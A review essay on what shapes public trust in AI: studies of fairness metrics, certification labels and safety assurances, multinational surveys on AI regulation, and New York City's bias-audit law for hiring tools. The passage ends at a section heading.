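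In 2016, the news outlet ProPublica argued that software for scoring the risk posed by criminal defendants was biased against Black people. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The company behind the software replied that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups. Bansak and Paulson recount that the article led to a wide debate about definitions of fairness.

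Researchers have proposed more than fifty fairness metrics, many of which conflict. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, describe the choice between them as a value judgment that depends on the setting. An engineer can calculate the metrics, but someone still has to judge whether a needless inspection is worse than a missed error and decide which groups to compare.

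The public doesn't agree on these judgments either. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, asked Americans to choose between two kinds of algorithm. One ignored characteristics such as race and predicted more accurately, while the other was less accurate but narrowed the gap between groups. Support for narrowing the gap fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew, and it was higher when the more accurate algorithm produced very unequal results. Democrats tended to prioritize equal results, while Republicans tended to prioritize accuracy. A company that announces a bias correction may therefore please some customers and annoy others, even if they all believe the announcement.

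A law that requires a bias test faces the same conflict, because somebody still has to choose the metric. But voters and courts can make a legislature or regulator defend its choice, whereas a company may never have to explain its own.

### What non-experts understand

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary Americans understand fairness metrics explained without jargon. They presented each metric as a rule that a hiring manager had to follow. One rule required the manager to make offers to the same fraction of unqualified men as of unqualified women. Participants then answered nine questions about what the rule allowed.

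In a first study, 147 people read about the simplest metric, demographic parity, which requires equal shares of male and female applicants to get offers. On average, they answered 6.2 of the nine questions correctly. A second study randomly assigned 349 people to one of four rules. The average score was 53% after the researchers dropped questions that measured understanding poorly. That is a weak result, because most of the original questions were true-or-false or yes-or-no, and a person who guesses gets about half of those right.

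Participants had the most trouble with the rule about false negatives, which in hiring are the qualified people who don't get an offer. Several couldn't see why an employer would turn down qualified candidates at all. Yet the job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues reacted strongly to the share of qualified applicants whom a system wrongly rejected. People can evidently use that number when it describes how many mistakes a system makes, but they seem to get confused when a rule requires the mistakes to be equally common in two groups.

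People with a university degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. People who understood a rule better liked it slightly less. The correlation was weak (−0.11) in the second study, but in the first, people who disagreed with the rule had also averaged more correct answers (7.0) than those who agreed (5.5). Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a metric also see its trade-offs. Educated people may instead be more critical of rules in general. Either way, the result gives a company little reason to expect that explaining its metric more clearly will win people over.

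Verheyden and colleagues built a better tool than a written rule, a dashboard that shows how a job-matching algorithm treats different groups, using four fairness metrics and an overall score. Staff from human resources (HR) departments helped design it. Then 35 other HR employees and 35 job seekers spent an average of 17 minutes using it to look for biases in invented data.

Of these 70 people, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice, such as age. But they understood the scores poorly, with a median result of 40% on a comprehension test before the tasks and 43% afterwards. People who did well on the test were no better at spotting the bias. The dashboard displays the worst-scoring groups prominently, so users could name the right one without knowing what the metrics measured.

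Participants were also bad at judging their own understanding. Those already familiar with fairness metrics felt they understood the dashboard much better than others did, but they scored little or no better on the test. HR employees did no better than job seekers. This is a problem for laws that require human oversight of hiring software, because the overseers will often be HR employees, and the most confident of them may not understand the numbers.

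Technical information may work better when it concerns a person's own case. In a pilot study reported in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) told 58 people about applicants whom an automated system had refused a loan. Some participants saw only the facts that the system had used. Others also saw how important each fact was and three changes that would have led to approval, such as a different loan amount. This fuller explanation gave an applicant something to act on, unlike a comparison of false positive rates. It raised the system's trustworthiness rating from 2.9 to 3.8 out of 5. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller, and the researchers urge great caution about the numbers.

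### Why removing bias can seem unfair

Employees may not welcome an algorithm that treats everyone alike, even if it replaces a prejudiced manager. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) argue in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* that employees may see the algorithm as reductionistic, because it turns a person's qualities into numbers and leaves out the context. For example, a saleswoman whose figures fell while she was training two new colleagues would want her manager to know why.

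Newman and colleagues ran four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a field experiment with 1,654 people in a large organisation. Participants judged decisions by algorithms to be less fair than identical decisions by humans. They assumed the algorithm used less accurate information because it couldn't take context into account.

Newman and colleagues tested an explanation based on accuracy for the complaint about being "reduced to a number", although it sounds like a complaint about disrespect, which would fit the relational account of procedural justice. If people object because they think the algorithm has missed something important, they have an instrumental reason to want a human review, which would let them supply the missing facts. Correcting the model for bias wouldn't help, since a model can treat men and women equally and still have no information about the two new colleagues.

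These experiments compared humans with algorithms, so they don't show how people would react if an employer replaced a biased algorithm with a corrected one. People also don't always prefer a human. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, most participants chose an algorithm to redistribute their earnings. They may have minded an algorithm less because splitting up tokens involves hardly any context for it to ignore. *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch's (2026) review of economic experiments since 2020, concludes that the evidence challenges simple accounts of aversion to algorithms.

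### Five facts about an AI company

Most people will never see a fairness metric, but they may hear about the company that made the software. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) tested which facts about a company matter most to people's trust in it. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore each rated how much they trusted 40 invented AI companies. The researchers treated each person's first 13 ratings as practice and analysed the other 27, for a total of 16,200.

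The companies varied in five characteristics, each with three versions. A company with the worst version of all five got a grade of about 2.9. The table shows how much each better version added.

| Characteristic | Worst version | Middle version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Doesn't explain how its technology works | Explains selectively: +0.87 | Explains fully: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Has no vision of how its technology benefits society and ignores customer feedback | Has a vision but ignores feedback: +0.69 | Has a vision and lets feedback guide development: +1.52 |
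| Standards | Follows its own internal standards | Follows national industry standards: +0.47 | Follows international industry standards: +0.62 |
| Data | Trains on a small amount of public data | Trains on a large amount of public data: +0.43 | Trains on a small amount of data designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Reliability | Technology works in standard environments | Also works in certain complex ones: +0.12 | Also works in a variety of complex ones: +0.14 |

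Transparency and benevolence mattered most, and they reinforced each other. A company with the best version of both scored about 0.4 points higher than their separate effects would predict. Prissé and colleagues take this as a sign that people believe a company's stated good intentions when its actions support them.

Much of the effect of benevolence came from feedback. A company that already had a vision for society gained 0.83 points when it also took customers' views into account, more than the full difference between internal and international standards. This is some evidence that voice matters, though customers who send in suggestions have much less at stake than applicants who contest a rejection.

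In a second part of the experiment, respondents chose which of two companies they trusted more. Each company had the middle version of every characteristic except one. When both exceptions were good, respondents chose the transparent company most often (72% of the time on average), then the benevolent company (65%), the one with international standards (58%), the one with reliable technology (38%) and the one with specially designed data (17%).

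When the exceptions were bad, respondents were least likely to choose the company that explained nothing (37% of the time), followed by the company that followed only its own standards (40%). They were most likely to choose the company with limited technology (64%). External standards therefore looked more important in these comparisons than in the grades, perhaps because a company that sets its own rules is more noticeable next to one that doesn't.

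Prissé and colleagues conclude that technical performance matters little because people assume the technology will be good enough for their needs. But they measured performance by the range of environments in which the technology works, not by how often it makes mistakes, which was one of the two most important features for job seekers in the hiring experiment. Someone who wants a translation app for a holiday might not care whether it can translate medieval poetry, but she would care if it got every tenth sentence wrong.

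The result for data has a similar weakness. The researchers intended specially designed data to be the best option, but its description also said the amount was limited, and respondents may have mainly noticed this limit.

The experiment can't show whether people trust laws more than engineering, because the researchers left out government regulation and certification. Experts had advised them to do this because they thought neither yet had practical meaning. The experiment included only industry standards, and nothing in the descriptions suggested that a public authority enforced them.

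### When a government promises safeguards

*Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, by Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, reports two survey experiments in Belgium that came closer to that comparison. All respondents read about three ways the federal government was using AI: to find potholes, to detect tax fraud and to track crowds at events through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and that it wasn't always clear why a program made a certain decision. The researchers then randomly assigned safeguards for some respondents to read about.

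| Topic | What respondents read |
|---|---|
| Law | Independent data lawyers will supervise the projects, and a legal basis will define what the government can and can't use AI for |
| Ethics | Decisions will always be completely explainable, and AI will serve citizens' interests |
| Data | The government will use only its own data, or only anonymised data from companies |
| Human control | Trained civil servants will evaluate the program's output before any final decision |
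| Fairness | Civil servants will study every project for discrimination and add strict checks where the risk is high |
| Security | A tamper-proof record will show who has tried to access the data |

One experiment covered the first three topics and the other covered the last three. Hardly any of the texts changed how much people trusted the projects, supported them or were willing to share data. The fairness and security texts showed hints of a small benefit, but Kleizen and colleagues don't consider it robust. The legal text did no better than the others.

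In one of the few experiments that tested both legal and technical assurances, neither had much effect. This result doesn't fit well with the claim that people trust legal rules more than technical safeguards. However, the legal text described a law that didn't exist yet, and the government had hired the lawyers who were supposed to supervise it. An existing law with an independent enforcer might have had more effect.

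People's existing attitudes predicted their answers far better than the texts did. Those who worried about privacy or felt they had experienced discrimination trusted the projects less. One respondent described losing benefits because a computer had swapped a date between her and her mother, and a paragraph about careful civil servants is unlikely to outweigh an experience like that.

Kleizen and colleagues had expected something like this from earlier interviews. Officials were generally optimistic that they could make each AI project trustworthy through technical, ethical and legal work. Non-governmental organisations paid less attention to a project's details and judged it by what they knew of government AI in general, including past scandals.

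Information about what AI achieves can have a larger effect. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed about 1,200 people in the UK scenarios about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some, human officials did all the work. In others, AI handled routine tasks and made the service more efficient. The AI scenarios raised trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71. But they also increased people's sense of losing control over government decisions, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

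The rise in trust comes partly from the questions used to measure it. One of the two items in the trust score asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and a story about efficient AI encourages people to say yes. The loss of control is harder to attribute to the study's wording, because this version of the story mentioned no drawbacks.

Other respondents read about the same benefits along with one of three problems: the government might become unable to manage without AI, its decisions might be hard to understand, or they might be hard to challenge. Each problem made trust lower than it was when human officials did the work. The average sense of lost control rose from 4.14 with human officials to between 5.36 and 5.43.

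People reacted strongly to decisions they can't challenge, as procedural justice research would suggest. But they reacted just as strongly to dependence on AI, which isn't directly related to the right to a hearing, so they may have been responding to bad news about AI in general. The experiment also didn't test whether adding a right of appeal would undo the negative effect.

### Seals, certificates and proofs

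A certification label replaces technical details with the simple message that somebody has checked the system. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about these labels. The labels raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially when more was at stake. The interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy, but were less sure it could settle doubts about how well a system performs. Scharowski's dissertation describes the evidence that explanations increase trust as inconclusive, so labels may have an advantage over explanations.

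A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser at an online bank invest some of it. The adviser was either a human or one of three versions of an AI system. One version came with no assurance. Another had a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for car inspections. The third had a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

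A proof is a much stronger assurance than a test because it covers every possible input. It could guarantee, for instance, that a client who wants to avoid risk will never get a risky portfolio, whatever else she enters. Testers can try only a limited number of cases, and a customer may resemble none of them.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
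| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, proven correct | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. People invested a little more with the version that had the proof, but the differences between the three AI versions were small enough to be due to chance. The assurances did make people feel they had a clearer idea of how the system worked.

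The researchers then told half the participants that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher among those told of a gain, although the text named the market as one of the reasons for the result. The investment's return, which may have been luck, affected trust more than the mathematical guarantee, which participants had ignored.

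The wording may have weakened the assurances. Participants were told that the certificate didn't ensure that the certified system functioned correctly, and that the proof didn't ensure that the system with a proof followed proper standards and processes. The system with neither had no such warning. Labels should state their limits, but this comparison can't show how people would have responded to a label without a disclaimer. Participants also had no money of their own at stake.

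Tausch and colleagues mention another possible reason, a "trust tipping point" that earlier research found for seals on websites. A seal increases trust mainly in sites that people don't already trust much. If the same is true of AI, a certificate might increase trust in an unknown start-up more than in an established bank.

Who issues the label seems to matter as well. Many interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked the idea of a central body producing AI labels. Some worried that the technical metrics on a label would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. The interviewees also expressed some scepticism about regulation, though less often than about AI.

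### Safety tests of the most powerful models

The companies that develop the most powerful AI models also publish descriptions of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour before criminals do. They publish safety frameworks too, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model is too dangerous.

Very few experiments have tested how the public reacts to technical fairness and safety information. Most research on the effects of technical assurances concerns hiring, lending, investment or public services. The robo-adviser study is among the closest matches, but an investment tool that loses money is very different from a chatbot that could help someone build a weapon.

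Polls offer only indirect evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside assessments of AI companies, cites recent polling in which Americans favoured evaluation by independent experts over self-assessment by companies, and even over direct testing by the government. It also describes growing public scepticism about "safety-washing", in which companies make themselves look safer than they are. But people who say they prefer independent tests might not trust a model more after reading its test results.

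A red-teaming report might even reduce trust. A good one describes the failures the testers found, and a reader who had never worried about a chatbot's knowledge of poisons may start to worry. A company that finds and fixes fifty problems could then seem worse than one that never looked for any. An experiment could test this by showing people the same model with no report, a report of problems the company fixed, and a report of no problems.

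### Three explanations for the weak effects

Technical information might have little effect because people can't check it, because the party that provides it has an interest in looking good, or because people already assume that the technology works. These explanations predict different results, and the experiments give some idea of which explanations are right.

The low scores on tests of fairness metrics show that most people couldn't check a company's claims themselves. But this can't fully explain how people respond, because the Belgian promise that a civil servant would evaluate every decision is easy to understand and had no clear effect either. In Singapore, people gave much higher grades to companies that explained their technology fully, although they never saw an explanation and might not have understood one. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people expect others in society to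 evaluate the technology for them, in which case trust would depend on whether somebody competent can check a claim.

The companies' self-interest could explain why people in Singapore so often avoided those that set their own standards. The TÜV certificate came from an outside body and still didn't raise trust, but that may be because of the disclaimer, so it isn't decisive evidence against this explanation. A better test would show all readers the same safety result in the same words, but attribute it to the company for some and to a regulator or a university laboratory for others. Any difference in trust would then have to come from the source.

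The idea that people take good performance for granted has the least support. If they did, news that AI makes public services more efficient shouldn't have raised trust in the British government, and job seekers shouldn't have cared so much about error rates. The German participants rated their trust in the AI advisers at only about 3 out of 5 before they heard how the investment had done, so they weren't assuming the system worked well. People may assume that an AI product can do its ordinary job, which would explain why extra capabilities didn't impress participants in Singapore, but they don't seem to assume that it makes no mistakes.

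The design of the experiments may also explain some of the weak effects. Effects were large in Singapore and in the hiring experiment, where everyone saw many companies or systems and the features that varied were easy to notice. In the Belgian and German experiments, each person saw only one version, and the assurances hardly mattered. A person may choose a certified system over an uncertified one when she sees both, but trust the certified one no more than usual when she sees it alone. Job applicants normally deal with one employer's system at a time, so the single-version experiments are probably the better guide to whether a safeguard will raise their trust, while the choice experiments are the better guide to which safeguard they would pick.

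## Whether trust is higher where AI is regulated

In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Knowles and Richards argue that the public trusts or distrusts AI as a whole, so technical information about individual systems may do little for trust. They argue that people distrust AI because they see no working system of regulation that would keep it safe. If this is right, trust should be higher where effective AI laws are in force.

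### Trusting the system behind the machine

A job applicant doesn't choose the software that screens her, and she may not know it exists. Even if she learned to assess one AI system, she would encounter dozens of others in banks, shops and hospitals. Knowles and Richards conclude that ordinary people can only relate to "AI-as-an-institution", the whole arrangement of companies, rules and enforcers.

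People already trust other complicated things this way. Patients take a white coat as the sign of a doctor and rarely ask to see exam results. Computer users don't worry about the chips in their machines, which have to meet industry standards.

Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards say an institution needs three things before people will trust it: signs that people understand, such as a doctor's white coat, norms, and somebody with the power to enforce those norms. People take the norms seriously only if they see rule-breakers punished. In 2021 Knowles and Richards found AI weak on all three. Many statements of ethical principles existed, but few showed how to put them into practice. Discrimination law already covered AI, but a woman whom a program has marked down can rarely tell that it has, so she is unlikely to sue.

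The remedy Knowles and Richards propose needs engineering as well as law. Companies would document how they built and tested each system, outside experts would audit the documents, and regulators would be ready to act on the findings. The public wouldn't have to read any of it. Knowles and Richards expect that explaining to the public how AI works would erode trust, because it implies that people have to check AI for themselves. The Singapore experiment by Prissé and colleagues suggests otherwise, since companies that fully explained their technology gained the most trust, although participants never had to read an explanation.

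If missing regulation causes distrust, we should expect the following:

- People who believe that regulation protects them trust AI more than people who don't.
- People who know about AI laws trust AI more than people who have never heard of any.
- Understanding how AI works makes little difference.
- Countries with working AI laws have more trust in AI than similar countries without them.
- Trust rises after a law takes effect, provided people can see somebody enforcing it.

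### A survey of 47 countries

The largest body of evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. Each respondent answered questions about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in human resources.

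Overall, 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI, which meant relying on its output or sharing information with it. The share was 52% for AI in healthcare and 42% for AI in human resources. People had more faith in AI's technical ability (65%) than in its safety and ethics (52%).

Gillespie and colleagues then used a statistical model of 46,524 people's answers to estimate which attitudes best predict trust.

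| Attitude | Coefficient for trust in AI |
|---|---|
| Belief that current safeguards are sufficient, combined with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI | 0.62 |
| Expecting benefits from AI | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of AI, skill in using it and training | 0.11 |
| Concern about its risks | −0.08 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations. The model predicts that a person who scores one standard deviation higher than another on safeguards and confidence, but the same on the other attitudes, will score 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust. Together, the four attitudes account for 79% of the variation in trust.

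As Knowles and Richards would expect, people who believe that somebody has AI under control trust it much more, while understanding AI hardly matters.

### What the 0.62 leaves open

The number in the top row of the table can't show that regulation creates trust, partly because it combines the belief that safeguards are sufficient with confidence in governments, technology companies, universities and hospitals. A person could score high because she has confidence in Google. The study does report a simple correlation with trust for each part, 0.67 for safeguards and 0.54 for confidence in organisations, so the belief about safeguards is itself correlated with trust.

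However, that belief overlaps with trust itself. The researchers measured it using four statements: regulation is adequate, current law helps make AI safe, there are enough processes to protect against problems, and there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with AI. People who trust AI are already comfortable with it, so they will tend to agree with the last statement, whatever they know about safeguards.

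Although 83% of respondents weren't aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, 43% considered the safeguards sufficient. Even if everyone who knew of a law was satisfied, about a quarter of all respondents called the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any. They must have been going by a general impression. Some may have assumed that somebody must be controlling a technology in such wide use, in which case their trust in AI came first and led them to believe it was regulated.

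Optimism about technology could also produce both attitudes. An optimist may assume that AI works well and that the authorities have it under control, without either belief causing the other. In *Conditional Values* (2026), Flanders and Nungsari analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of whether people thought AI was good for humanity, and it was among the leading predictors in every national sample. The Melbourne model includes the benefits people expect from AI but not this broader optimism.

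### Laws and technical monitoring on one list

Respondents to the same survey also said whether certain legal and technical measures would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Few studies have covered both kinds of measures together.

| Condition | Agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Somebody monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train staff to use it responsibly | 84% |
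| A human can correct, override or challenge it | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern its use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party has assured it | 74% |

Laws and technical monitoring tied in this survey, which counts against the claim that people want legal rules more than technical measures. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's British survey, laws came first. Unlike the British respondents, people in this survey judged each condition separately, which makes it easy to agree with everything, and most did. The item on laws also mentions "policies", which could include a company's own.

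The low score for independent assurance is odd, because Americans in other polls favoured independent experts over companies and officials. Some respondents may not have understood the phrase "assured by an independent third party", which is auditors' language.

### Comparing countries

Of the groups of countries surveyed, the EU had the most comprehensive AI law, the AI Act. Gillespie and colleagues found that people covered by the Act were no more likely than people in other advanced economies to know of any AI regulation or to consider it adequate. Their trust in AI was no higher either. On a scale from 1 to 7, the published national scores for trust average 3.8 in the 19 advanced economies inside the EU and 3.9 in the 11 outside it.

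Knowles and Richards can fairly reply that their argument is about visible enforcement, and that nobody had seen the law at work because the survey ended before the Act's first obligations began on 2 February 2025. But this reply also makes their argument harder to refute, because whenever a country has a law but no trust in AI, one can say that the enforcement wasn't visible enough.

EU residents had already had rights over automated decisions under the GDPR for years, but they show no obvious lead in trust either. The comparison is imprecise because it groups Britain and Norway with non-EU countries, although Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU and Norway applies it without being a member.

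Awareness of AI laws fits the argument better. Among advanced economies, awareness was highest in Norway (32%), followed by Estonia, Latvia, Singapore and Switzerland (24% each). Trust averaged 4.2 in these five countries and 3.7 in the other 25. But about 43% of people in the five had some training in AI, compared with about 30% in the others. People with training were more likely to know about AI laws and to trust AI. Knowing about the laws might have reassured people, or those who knew about them might already have followed AI and liked it.

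India is the strongest evidence that the amount of law doesn't explain people's trust in AI or whether they think the safeguards are sufficient. It had no comprehensive AI law, but its respondents gave their safeguards the highest rating in the survey, 5.3 out of 7, and their trust in AI was 5.2. China, where 49% of people knew of AI rules, also scored high on both. The EU's advanced economies rated their safeguards at 3.8 on average.

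Emerging and advanced economies differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of law. People in the emerging economies were more likely to use AI regularly, and 82% felt optimistic about it, compared with 61% in the advanced economies. The researchers also recruited through online panels, which overrepresent young, urban and university-educated people in emerging economies.

### Denmark and Romania

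*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) draws on several surveys of Denmark and Romania, which have the highest and lowest use of generative AI in the EU. Because both countries are EU members, comparing them holds EU law constant. The figures on trust in AI and safeguards come from the Melbourne study, and those on national institutions come from the spring 2026 Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey.

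| | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the past three months (2025) | 48% | 18% |
| Trust the legal system | 90% | 45% |
| Trust parliament | 67% | 25% |
| Trust the government | 59% | 31% |
| Say that AI needs regulation | 71% | 70% |
| Consider current AI safeguards sufficient | 36% | 47% |
| Trust in AI (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Danes trust their legal system twice as much as Romanians trust theirs, but they don't trust AI any more. If people trusted AI because they trusted the institutions that enforce the law, Danes should trust AI much more than Romanians do.

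The row on safeguards is more surprising, because Romanians were 11 points more likely to find the safeguards sufficient even though both countries come under the AI Act and the GDPR. Differences in national law or in how well each country enforces EU rules could explain some of the gap, but Romanians probably weren't reporting better enforcement, since fewer than half of them trust their courts and other legal institutions. They may have expected less of a safeguard, or had less experience of AI going wrong.

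Lucau and colleagues conclude that trust in AI depends more on how people think AI is governed than on their general trust in institutions. Their results fit that explanation, but with only two countries, they would fit many others too. The gap in trust between Romania and Denmark is also small, and 56% of the Romanian sample had a degree, compared with 45% of the Danish sample, which may have raised the Romanian scores.

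The pair fits a wider pattern. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) compared 38 countries and found that people tended to trust AI more where they trusted each other less. The correlation was −0.35, so differences in trust between people account for about 12% of the variation in trust in AI. The paper attributes this to substitution, in which AI appeals to people who expect others to treat them badly. Someone who thinks the clerk at the permit office wants a bribe might prefer a machine. Flanders and Nungsari contrast this with a "stewardship" route, in which people welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it. Both routes may exist, even in the same country, but their survey didn't include questions that would distinguish them.

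Substitution seriously complicates the institutional argument. It would mean that some people trust AI because they think badly of the authorities, which is nearly the opposite of what Knowles and Richards describe.

### When distrust comes first

The polls could also reflect the reverse, with distrust creating demand for rules. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Aghion, Algan and colleagues showed that countries where people distrust each other regulate business more heavily. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a company legally. Distrust was also associated with wanting more regulation. In surveys from the 1990s, about 92% of Russians thought the government should control wages, compared with no more than a third of Swedes.

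The puzzle is why people who think their government is corrupt want it to do more. Aghion and colleagues answered it with a model of an imaginary society in which anyone can start a business worth between 0 and 1, or ½ on average. Honest founders harm nobody. Each dishonest founder pollutes or cheats, at a cost to society of $e$, which is more than ½. If a share $u$ of the population is dishonest and nobody regulates business, the society gets

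$$\frac{1}{2} - ue$$

With regulation, every founder needs an official's permission. Honest officials can't tell who is dishonest, so they turn everyone away. Dishonest officials let in anyone who pays a bribe of ½, which honest founders refuse to do. A business therefore opens only when a dishonest founder meets a dishonest official, which happens with probability $u^2$, and only if it is worth more than the bribe. Half of businesses are, and those are worth ¾ on average. The society then gets

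$$\frac{u^2}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} - e\right)$$

Suppose the harm $e$ is 0.8. If 10% of people are dishonest, society gets 0.42 without regulation and roughly nothing with it, so people vote against regulation. If everybody is dishonest, society loses 0.30 without regulation and only 0.025 with it. Every official takes bribes, but the bribes still keep half of the harmful businesses out. A total ban would eliminate the remaining loss, so people ask for even more government even though they know it is corrupt.

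With AI companies in place of the founders, the model predicts much of what pollsters have found. People think the companies will cut corners, so they want laws, even if they have a low opinion of the officials who would enforce them. They choose laws when asked what would make them more comfortable, and they say that there aren't enough safeguards now. Knowles and Richards predict the same answers. The two accounts differ only in what they predict after a law takes effect. If missing regulation caused the distrust, good regulation should reduce it, but if the distrust came first, a law might protect people without making them any more trusting.

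Aghion and colleagues argue that regulation can discourage trust. In their model, heavy regulation gives dishonest officials a chance to take bribes, so honesty is less rewarding and fewer people choose it. They don't claim that causation runs only from regulation to distrust, and the link between the two disappears when they look at poor countries alone.

Their theory concerns distrust of people in general, and in that form it poorly predicts support for regulating AI. Romanians distrust their institutions far more than Danes do, but the two nations are equally keen to regulate AI. Finland is a high-trust Nordic country where opening a business takes little paperwork, yet Finns were the keenest in the Melbourne survey to regulate AI, at 86%.

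The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people who distrust AI and the companies behind it are more likely to want it regulated. Finns also had the lowest trust in AI of any country in the survey, while Indians, among the most trusting, were the least keen to regulate it (48%). *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* reports the same pattern among individual Americans. Those who trusted AI companies or AI technology were less likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI.

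That survey also found that people who trusted the government supported such measures more, which the model doesn't predict. But in the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, trust in government made no difference. The American questions partly measured whether people thought the government was competent to regulate AI, and that belief very likely affects whether they want it to try. A person can want regulation because she distrusts the companies, and want it more because she thinks the regulator is capable.

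### Before and after a law

To find out whether a law raises trust, researchers need to measure trust before and after it, preferably with a comparison group the law doesn't cover. The Melbourne team surveyed 17 of its countries in both 2022 and 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. The average rating of the safeguards stayed at 4.0 out of 7, so a loss of faith in regulation can't explain the overall fall in trust.

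South Korea's rating of the safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0, the largest increase in any of the 17 countries, but willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1. In Germany both scores fell. Across the 17 countries, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.3 between changes in the two scores, which could easily be chance with so few countries. Among individuals at a single moment, the belief that safeguards are sufficient is strongly associated with trust in AI, but the two seem to move together much less over time.

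The EU adopted the AI Act between the two surveys, so the same figures allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Willingness to rely on AI fell by about 0.3 points on average both in the five EU countries (Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands) and in the eight other advanced economies. Adopting the law evidently didn't prevent trust from falling in the EU as it did elsewhere. However, most people hadn't heard of the law, and we can infer little from this comparison about what happens when a regulator starts to enforce one.

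Lucau and colleagues report that the share of Danes using generative AI privately rose from 33% to 62% between October 2023 and December 2025, while an index of Danes' trust in AI stayed at 0.41. The Act's bans took effect during that period, with no visible rise in trust. But few Danes are likely to have encountered a banned system, and without data from a similar country outside the EU, we can't tell whether trust would have fallen without the bans.

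This evidence doesn't show whether regulating AI makes people trust it more. The surveys show that people who think AI is well regulated trust it more, but not which attitude came first. Researchers could answer part of the question with an experiment in which they tell a random half of participants about an existing law that has led to a fine.

The EU's rules for recruitment software, delayed until December 2027, offer another chance to test this. Researchers could survey the same job seekers before and after that date, in EU countries and in similar countries outside the EU, and ask whether they had heard of the rules. If regulation builds trust in the way Knowles and Richards describe, trust in hiring software should rise more inside the EU than outside it, and mainly among people who know that somebody is enforcing the law.

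## Whether legal rules deliver the protection people expect

A law could make people trust AI hiring more without protecting them any better, so the preference for legal rules is justified only if the rules work. New York City has one of the longest records for checking whether they do. Its Local Law 144 has required employers to audit certain hiring software for bias since July 2023.

### What New York's law requires

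The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists three conditions for using such a tool: the tool must have had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit must be public, and candidates or employees must have received certain notices.

The auditor, who must be independent of the employer, works out what share of each sex and racial group the tool selects, and then compares the groups:

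$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that it selects}}$$

If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule".

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it doesn't bar an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, though an applicant might assume it does. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that an employer whose audit reveals a disparity has no duty under this law to act on it. Other discrimination laws still apply, but someone has to invoke them.

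The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool counts if its output is the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to overrule other conclusions. Companies judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer that gives a tool's score more weight than anything else needs an audit, but an employer that uses the same tool and gives the score and the interview equal weight doesn't. Applicants can't see how an employer weighs the score, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

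### How many employers published audits

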